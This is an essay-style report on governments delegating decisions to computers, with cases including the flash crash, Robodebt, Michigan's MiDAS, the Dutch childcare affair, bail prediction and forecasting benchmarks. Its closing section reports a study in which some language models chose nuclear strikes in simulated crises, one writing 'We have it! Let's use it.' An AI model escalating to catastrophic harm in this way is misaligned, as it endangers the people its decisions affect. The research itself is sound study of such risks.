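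Separate programs can also fail together by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. According to American market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the market. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Other automated traders withdrew as prices fell, and some shares briefly changed hands for a penny.

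The fall in prices could have happened without an ordinary bug in anyone's program. The futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. The regulators' account is disputed, and prosecutors later accused a trader in London of contributing to the fall by placing orders he meant to cancel, but there is wide agreement that the pause helped.

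Regulators then introduced more pauses. At first, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. Under the current market-wide rules, a fall of 7% or 13% during the day stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts worked as designed four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds added to the confusion, because traders could not value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

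Markets are an encouraging example of recovery because a brief halt in trading does little harm. The equivalent for a tax program might be returning to last year's rates. But some decisions can't be paused this way. If a government stops responding to a bank run or an epidemic, it has still made a choice, and the crisis continues.

### Chile's control room

In July 1971 Chile's socialist government asked the British management scientist Stafford Beer to help it run the industries it was nationalizing. His Project Cybersyn was supposed to send daily figures on production, supplies and absences from factories by telex to a computer in Santiago. Software would look for unusual changes and alert the factory. If the factory did not solve the problem within a set time, the system would alert the next level of management. An economic simulator would predict the effects of policies, and officials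 would discuss the results in an operations room.

Only the telex network came into regular use. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, officials used it to keep supplies moving into the capital with only about 200 trucks. By May 1973 the project included about a quarter of the nationalized firms to some degree, according to the historian Eden Medina, but engineers seem to have modelled only about twenty factories. The military overthrew the government that September and destroyed the operations room.

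Cybersyn is very weak evidence about delegating decisions to computers. Beer meant it to advise people and give factories more freedom to manage themselves. Its success during the strike came from officials exchanging messages by telex. Nobody had time to find out whether the simulator could predict the effects of a policy.

The project was part of a longer dispute about whether anyone could plan a whole economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not tell which uses of steel or labour were worth their cost. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short. In the 1960s he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. The Soviet Union started planning a national computer network for this purpose in 1962, but in 1970 it refused to provide the necessary money.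 In 1993 the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued that computers had made detailed planning practical.

Lange's side now has the stronger argument on computing power, but Friedrich Hayek's objection has lasted longer. He argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy uses is local and temporary, such as which ship is sailing half empty, and that no central office could collect it all. Firms now record much of this automatically, which weakens the objection. But a factory manager whose supplies depend on his reports has a reason to exaggerate what he needs, so collecting more data will not necessarily give planners more accurate information.

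Supporters of planning sometimes point out that Walmart and Amazon already plan on the scale of small countries, but a single national plan would remove two advantages these companies have. The companies can look up the prices of nearly everything they buy, and if one plans badly, its customers can shop elsewhere.

### Taxes for simulated workers

The AI Economist is a more direct attempt to compute policy. Zheng and colleagues built a simulation in which workers collect wood and stone, trade with each other, and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others. A separate program, the planner, sets tax rates for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers.

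The workers and the planner learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Each worker tries to earn money without working too hard, and the planner tries to raise whichever measure of welfare it has been given. The workers change their behaviour when taxes change, so the planner has to learn how they will respond. To stop the learning from becoming chaotic, the researchers first let the workers practise under many random tax rates.

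In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner found almost the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which in theory gives the best taxes for that economy. In the more complicated world, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, it improved average wellbeing by more than 8% and the product of equality and productivity by more than 12%. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%.

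The formula did worse partly because it ignores how workers affect each other. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sold them earned less. The builder also learned to reduce its total tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, but the planner still improved welfare.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each policy. This is true inside the simulation, but a government would need to know whether real people adapt in the same way. The simulated workers are perfectly selfish and try to be rational, and their world has no companies, public services, families or elections. The researchers could not intuitively explain the tax rates the planner chose, which makes it harder to judge whether those rates would work elsewhere. They say the results are not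 ready for real policy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up, also states that its authors do not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

### Letting players vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a program at DeepMind to win votes, so that they didn't have to choose a welfare formula. They tested it with real people playing a game for money. In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then shared out according to a set of rules. One player always started each round with ten coins, and in most games the other three started with fewer.

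Sharing the fund equally gives players a reason to keep their coins, because a player who puts in one coin creates 1.6 coins but gets only 0.4 of them. Paying each player 1.6 times their own contribution removes this problem but preserves the initial inequality. A third scheme rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute. It helps the poorer players but can discourage the rich player from contributing.

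The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted, then had a program search for the rules that would win the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people played under the program's rules and one of three rival schemes, then voted on which to use in a final game. The program's rules won 66.2% of the votes against equal sharing, 60.8% against paying people for their own contributions, and 54.5% against the third scheme. But in the most unequal games, they had no reliable advantage over the third scheme.

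The program's rules favoured poorer players who gave a large share of what they had, and returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. They won 63.3% of the votes against rules applied by people who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. That is an impressive result against beginners, but a win against experienced policymakers would be stronger.

One of the experiments also raises a doubt about the AI Economist. Koster and colleagues trained one program on imitations of people and another on simulated players who rationally pursued their own earnings. The second program learned to neglect the rich player in unequal games. Real rich players responded by contributing less, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the program trained on imitations. So even in a game with four players and fixed rules, assuming rational behaviour led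 to wrong predictions of how people would react.

The game left out much of what makes redistribution hard in practice. The players had not earned their starting coins, could not leave, and had no history with each other. They also tried both sets of rules before voting, which citizens can rarely do. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a program built to win majorities could neglect minorities, and they reject the idea that their results support "AI government". They present the method as a way to design policies for people to consider.

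Later projects have made the simulated people more varied. In 2025 Koster and colleagues used simulations of human players to train a program that managed a shared pool of resources. They studied its behavior and derived a simpler rule that people could understand, and players preferred it. The same year, Seth Karten and colleagues built an "LLM Economist", in which language models played workers with backgrounds based on census data while another model proposed taxes. Someone would still have to check whether a model playing a nurse responds to a tax as nurses do.

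### Traffic lights and power grids

Many public decisions are more like landing an aircraft than planning an economy. SCOOT, a traffic system that British researchers developed in the 1970s, uses sensors in the road to detect approaching vehicles and shifts the timing of the lights by a few seconds. It makes the same kind of decision thousands of times a day, engineers can measure the resulting queues, and if the system fails, the lights can return to fixed timings. On power grids, computers adjust the output of generators every few seconds to keep the frequency steady. People have good reason to trust such systems, even though they affect whole cities or countries.

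*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI has succeeded where there are plenty of data, many chances to practise and stable institutions, and that this success is a poor guide to war, which lacks them. By the same test, AI is well suited to controlling traffic lights and poorly suited to managing an economic crisis. Setting benefit rates falls in between, because the data are plentiful but recipients can change their plans.

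Even the easier cases, such as timing traffic lights and running a power grid, are harder than they look. Someone has to decide how long pedestrians should wait so that cars can move, and if the program makes a road faster, more people may drive on it. A power grid can also fail all at once. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain caused protective equipment to disconnect generators, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning.

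Governments can also make some larger decisions more like these. Elected officials could choose the goal and let a program make only small changes to the current policy, or governments could try the program's tax rates in one region first. A regional trial would let them compare that region with others and limit the damage from a mistake. But people who expect the trial to end in two years may put off taking a job or making an investment until it does, so their behaviour may not show how they would respond to a permanent tax.

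## What happened when governments handed decisions to computers?

Governments have mostly let computers apply rules to individual cases rather than set economic policy. Inquiries and courts have documented serious harm from several of these programs. This happened even though applying rules looks easier than setting policy, since each decision resembles thousands of others, the law defines the right answer, and people who get a wrong answer can complain.

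### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each one. From July 2015 to November 2019, a program looked for people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the number of fortnights, and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight of the year. If this figure was higher than the reported earnings, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who couldn't received a demand for repayment.

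Suppose a woman works from July to December for $2,000 a fortnight, then stops to study. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her tax record for the year shows $26,000. From January to June she receives a student benefit of $500 a fortnight and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of those fortnights too. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 (a simplified version of the real rules), the program calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $5,200, although she owes nothing.

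Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Averaging works only for people whose pay hardly changes, and few benefit recipients have such steady pay. Austaxpolicy describes a study of benefit records in which fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year, and no more than about 10% did on any of the other payments examined. Averaging also tends to overstate what people earned while claiming benefits, because they claim when they are earning least.

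In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and reducing later benefits. Some claims concerned income from as far back as 2010, and many people would no longer have had the payslips they needed.

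Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, which required officials to use the income from each fortnight. The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman blamed many of the problems on poor planning, testing and risk management, but concluded that the scheme complied with the law (*Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, 2017).

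The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, had criticised him in 2023 for allowing Cabinet to be misled.

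The scheme stopped five years after the first legal warning, and compensation is taking much longer. In 2021 another judge approved a settlement of A$112 million. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, and in June 2026 the Federal Court replaced the settlement with one that adds A$475 million. People who repaid false debts can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual assessments start in mid-2028.

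Robodebt harmed welfare recipients and lost taxpayers money. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, and puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, even before the new settlement.

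### Accusations of fraud in Michigan

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, compared unemployed people's reports with those of their employers. When the two differed, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and judged claims going back to 2007.

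Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. The state asked for her weekly earnings, so she reported half of each payment for each week. Her employer reported what she had earned each week, and when the figures did not match, the program classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

People had 30 days to contest a fraud finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reports that, according to the state's Auditor General, many of the accused never received a notice, and only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

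Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of the cases found the program had been wrong 93% of the time. The full review, described in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The investigators seem to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with, and 44% is still a terrible error rate.

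The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. Earlier in 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that only 5% of reversals involved no overpayment. So the program often identified real payment errors, but it wrongly treated a mismatch and an unanswered letter as evidence of an intention to deceive, when payroll records contain no information about intentions. Some of the mismatches also resembled Robodebt's, because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency later discovered that the claimants had not earned them in the weeks for which they claimed benefits.

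The state stopped making fully automatic findings after about 22 months. It needed another two years to finish the review, which led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people who had lost money or property.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair lasted longer and involved less automation. The tax authority pays parents an allowance for childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a program that learned from past cases gave each application a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International pointed out in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials got no explanation for a high score, so they had little to go on except the score itself.

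The worst harm came from how people then interpreted the law. The authority treated entitlement as all or nothing. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of her own contribution to the fees, she might have to repay all €10,000. Parents whose conduct the authority classed as deliberate or grossly negligent could not get an ordinary payment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

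In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That year the national ombudsman also criticised the authority's treatment of the same group. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom had lost their homes or jobs. Taxpayers are now paying billions of euros for compensation and administration.

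### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled exams in England and told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual used the rankings but not the estimates. It used each school's results from the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, to predict how many of each grade the school should get. It then assigned the grades to students in rank order.

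Suppose the prediction for a class of 20 is two As, eight Bs, eight Cs and two Es, but the teacher thinks five students deserve As. The students ranked third, fourth and fifth get Bs, however good they are. The last two get Es, even if the teacher expected Cs.

In classes of about five or fewer, students received the grades their teachers had estimated, because a school's past results are a poor guide to how so few students will do. These estimates were generous on average, so the rule helped students in small classes, which are more common in private schools.

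Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades, or about 280,000, were lower than the teachers' estimates. After protests, the government dropped the method on 17 August and let each student keep the higher of the two grades. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and universities had to find room for students they had already turned away. So the teachers' estimates were flawed too, and Ofqual had a reason for not simply accepting them. Nobody could check either set of grades against exam results, because the exams never took place.

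The correction took only four days, partly because everyone got their results at once and could compare them with what their teachers expected. The teachers' grades were also available as a replacement. A person who received a Robodebt letter usually dealt with it alone, and could not easily tell whether the claim was a one-off mistake or a fault that affected thousands.

### Software, law or people?

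Defenders of automation can say that people caused these failures. Nataliya Ilyushina, who studies automated decisions, argues in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that the fault lay with people's judgment of what the machine could do, not with the machine. The inquiries mostly support her.

| Case | Did the program do what its designers intended? | What was wrong with the design or the policy? | What warnings did officials have? |
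|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, for the most part | It used annual averages where the law required fortnightly income | Legal advice in 2014 and many tribunal rulings |
| MiDAS | Mostly, though many notices never reached people | It treated a mismatch and silence as fraud | Most people who appealed won |
| Dutch benefits | Apparently | It counted foreign citizenship as a risk, and officials then demanded whole allowances back | A legal memo and an ombudsman's report in 2017 |
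| Exam grades | Yes | It judged students partly by their school's past results | A parliamentary committee's concerns in July and Scotland's reversal of a similar scheme two days before the results |

Ordinary bugs explain little of the harm. It would have been easy to prove that Robodebt's program satisfied its specification, but the proof would have been useless because the specification broke the law. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith described this gap between satisfying a specification and acting correctly. Robodebt's flaw was easier to foresee than his example of the moon rising over a radar station, because lawyers were telling officials what was wrong.

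Blaming people for a system's failures is a weaker defence of delegation than it seems, because a government that delegates decisions still needs people to write the rules, read the complaints and decide when to switch the system off. If they often do this badly, that is a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots likewise counted against the 737 MAX, even though its flight-control software, MCAS, did what Boeing had designed it to do.

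Automation also made the human mistakes worse. Clerks told to average incomes would also have created false debts, but more slowly, and some would probably have phoned an employer or refused. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that some officials may also have deferred to the output because they disliked uncertainty. In the Dutch affair, however, officials and judges did most of the damage, and the risk scores mainly helped to determine which families suffered it.

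### A system that works

We can't tell from these cases how often automated government fails, because public inquiries are held only into systems that cause trouble. Denmark's income tax is an example of a system that works. Since the late 1980s the tax authority has filled in most of people's returns for them. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid, and a program calculates the tax. People can check and correct the result each spring, though most employees don't need to change anything.

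The program uses much the same kind of data as Robodebt did, but the data show yearly totals, which are what income tax depends on. Most of the figures come from organisations that gain little by misreporting them. People see the calculation while they still remember the year, and a mistake usually costs a modest amount that the authority can refund. The authority does this every year, so it has a long record to learn from. That record may look slightly better than it should, since some people probably overlook a deduction, pay too much and never find out.

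Danish officials have also had failures. In 2013 the tax authority started using EFI, a program that automatically collected debts owed to the state. The government suspended it in 2015 after its lawyers found that EFI had collected some debts unlawfully, including some that were too old to collect. The authority could calculate taxes reliably but not debts, probably because debts come from many agencies, with different rules and less reliable records.

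### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot named Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for official documents. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama said Diella would award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

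He has a serious argument. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, while fair dealing is difficult in "a country of cousins". But the people who build the chatbot, write the tender criteria and enter the bids may also have relatives to favour. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of the risk that someone might manipulate the program.

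A year later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls the whole project a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations suggest that handing tenders to a program may move the opportunity for corruption to whoever controls the program, though they are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella's decisions.

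It is unclear whether Diella has made any such decisions. The decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he appears to hold the legal power. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). This role is much vaguer than awarding every tender. The actress Anila Bisha is suing because she agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant, but not to a minister. A court has refused to suspend Diella while her case continues.

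### Rules drafted by language models

Governments have also started using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write and review rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to suggest changes to its laws. Officials expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. That July the governor of Virginia ordered a review that would use AI to search the state's regulations for contradictions and for requirements that go beyond the law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

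In all four places, people still make the decisions, at least formally, and use the models for advice. Porto Alegre's councillors voted, the Emirati authorities approve new laws, and officials in Virginia choose which regulations to change. An American department normally has to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before an official signs the final version, and courts can strike it down. But a first draft settles many details that later readers may never question, and most councillors in Porto Alegre did not know that a model had been used.

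Some less conspicuous systems may have more real authority. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that no human makes the final decision in newer Australian assessment programs. It says a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, but the article says nothing had changed by April 2026.

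## Would machines decide better than the people they replace?

Robodebt's false debts would be a weaker argument against automation if the clerks it replaced had made as many mistakes. People also misread rules, get tired and favour their friends, and they keep making the decisions when a government rejects a machine. Supporters of delegation therefore ask for machines to be compared with the people they would replace, and in some kinds of decision the machines clearly do better.

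### The cost of refusing

Moor argued in 1979 that people can learn how good a computer is at an intellectual task only by gathering evidence, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded that much further progress was extremely unlikely. Dreyfus's forecast turned out to be wrong, but Moor was right to tell both sides that they lacked the evidence at the time.

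Moor then considered a rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves. He agreed that people enjoy the freedom to decide, and that a computer choosing which shoe they put on first would make their lives worse. But he rejected the rule because of cases like medicine. If computers' diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than doctors' did, he thought there would be "a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide".

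Suppose doctors choose the wrong treatment for 2% of 100,000 patients a year, and a program would do so for 1%. A health service that keeps the doctors in charge harms 1,000 extra patients every year. Nobody will hold a public inquiry into this, because each case looks like an ordinary medical mistake.

This is a serious problem for premise 1 of the argument against delegation, which requires evidence in proportion to the stakes. If people apply the premise only to machines, a bad human decision-maker can stay in place indefinitely while everyone waits for better evidence about the machine. If a program must get 299 crises right before it may handle one, we should also ask how many the finance minister has handled. Moor thought that computers might one day make the major decisions about running society better than people do, and that human life might improve substantially as a result.

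### Are people unfair to machines?

In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people often reject machines that would serve them better. He thinks people judge a program by whether it has any flaws, when they should ask whether it does the job better than whoever does it now. In studies he cites, patients preferred a human provider even when researchers told them the human was less effective. People also rated doctors who used computerised aids as less competent than doctors who relied on intuition.

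Woods takes another example from the roads. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in Arizona in 2018, and the governor announced no change of policy. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian there that year, he shut the programme down.

The governor had better reasons than Woods allows. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles, and at the rate for human drivers, the chance of a death over that distance was about 4%. One crash can't establish a rate, but it gave no reason to think the cars were safer. Woods also repeats the early police view that no driver could have avoided the collision. The NTSB later found that the car's sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

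His figures for Tesla have different weaknesses. Tesla reported one accident per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance system engaged, while American drivers in general had one per 492,000 miles. The company compiled its own figure, and drivers tend to use the system on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

Experiments provide better evidence of the bias. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let volunteers win money by relying on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Volunteers who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

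But *Algorithm Appreciation*, by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), reported the opposite tendency. Their volunteers, who had not seen any mistakes, gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. So people may trust a program too much until they see it fail and too little afterwards. The officials who launched Robodebt trusted it too much for four years.

It can still be reasonable to react more strongly to a program's mistake than to a doctor's, because the program's mistake affects every hospital that uses it.

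### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have long made the comparison Woods wants. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a student would do well, a prisoner would break parole or a psychiatric patient would recover. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

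Later reviews covered far more studies and mostly agreed with him. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues compared results from 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The experts often had more information than the formulas, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a larger difference in hiring. When employers combined test scores and interview ratings with a formula, the result had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance. When experts combined the same kinds of information in their heads, the correlation was 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.)

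Formulas outperform experts partly because they are consistent. Suppose a formula's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with what later happens, and an expert gives the facts the same weights as the formula, but his judgments also vary randomly from day to day. If this randomness accounts for 36% of the variation in his judgments, it alone lowers his correlation by a fifth, to 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4.

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a formula giving every factor equal weight often predicts better than experts do. He thought people were good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them. His view fits failures of automated government such as Robodebt, which combined its numbers correctly but used the wrong ones.

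Meehl also described the main exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he usually does, and someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take this into account, but any person would change the prediction. The moon over Thule was an exception of this kind. In most of the studies, experts who departed from the formula lost accuracy overall, presumably because they thought they saw such exceptions much more often than they occurred. But those studies covered hundreds of ordinary cases, so a rare exception couldn't affect the average much, whereas in a missile warning one exception can matter more than all the ordinary cases together.

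### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is one of the most careful comparisons of machines with officials. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. State law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The researchers had records of about 758,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013.

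The researchers trained a program on some of the cases to predict who would miss a court date, and tested it on others. The program used the defendant's age, current charge and past record, including earlier missed dates, but not race. It combined many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

The judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed a court date. According to the researchers' simulations, a court that followed the program could have cut missed dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people while keeping missed dates the same. The judges did particularly badly with the riskiest defendants. They released almost half of the 1% whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

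Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so when the program would release a man whom a judge jailed, the researchers can't tell from his file whether that would have been a mistake. They could assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. But the judge also saw him in court, and may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a family that had come to support him or a sign that he was about to run.

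Researchers dealt with part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assign cases roughly by who is on duty, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and 15 of those miss court, while strict judges release 80 and 12 miss court. Researchers can have the program choose the 10 riskiest of the 90 people released by the lenient judges and count them as jailed. If 7 of those 10 missed court, only 8 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the 80 released by the strict judges. The researchers can observe all of these outcomes because all 90 people were released.

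On this test, the program also beat the stricter judges in the real data. However, the test covers only decisions to jail more people. The estimate that a court could jail 41.9% fewer is less certain, because it depends on what would have happened if people whom even lenient judges jailed had been released. Judges may also care about more than missed court dates, but the researchers found that following the program could also reduce violent crime while jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants.

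The study is a simulation, so it doesn't show what would happen if real courts used the program. It is still good evidence that a machine can decide better than experienced officials whether to take away someone's freedom. This is a problem for those who oppose delegating any such decisions to machines, because on these figures the judges' errors put thousands of people in jail for no benefit.

### Forecasting against the best people

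Courts make hundreds of thousands of similar bail decisions, but a government's bigger decisions depend on forecasts about situations that may be new. Language models have become good at these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which models and people answer questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in the models' training data.

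ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In ForecastBench's results from October 2025, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, the best language model scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The best models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public.

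The institute calculated that, if the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have come out since, so the best ones may already match them. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting contest on the website Metaculus.

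If a program forecasts better than a government's advisers, the government has a strong reason to consult it. These scores are a weaker reason to let it decide, because they barely distinguish between very small probabilities. If an event never happens in the test questions, a forecaster who gives it a 1% chance each time scores 0.0001, and one who gives it a 0.1% chance scores 0.000001. The difference is negligible next to a typical average score of 0.1. But if the event is that an apparent missile attack is a false alarm, the two forecasters disagree by a factor of ten about the risk of destroying a city by mistake.

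### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have studied models in such situations by simulating crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world of eight nations, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (one neutral, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They did not tell the models that the world was a simulation.

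GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, between 0.13% and 0.21% of actions were nuclear. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per fortnight in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. In one explanation, it wrote of its nuclear weapons, "We have it! Let's use it." All the models built up their armed forces, and some escalated suddenly in ways that the researchers could not predict.

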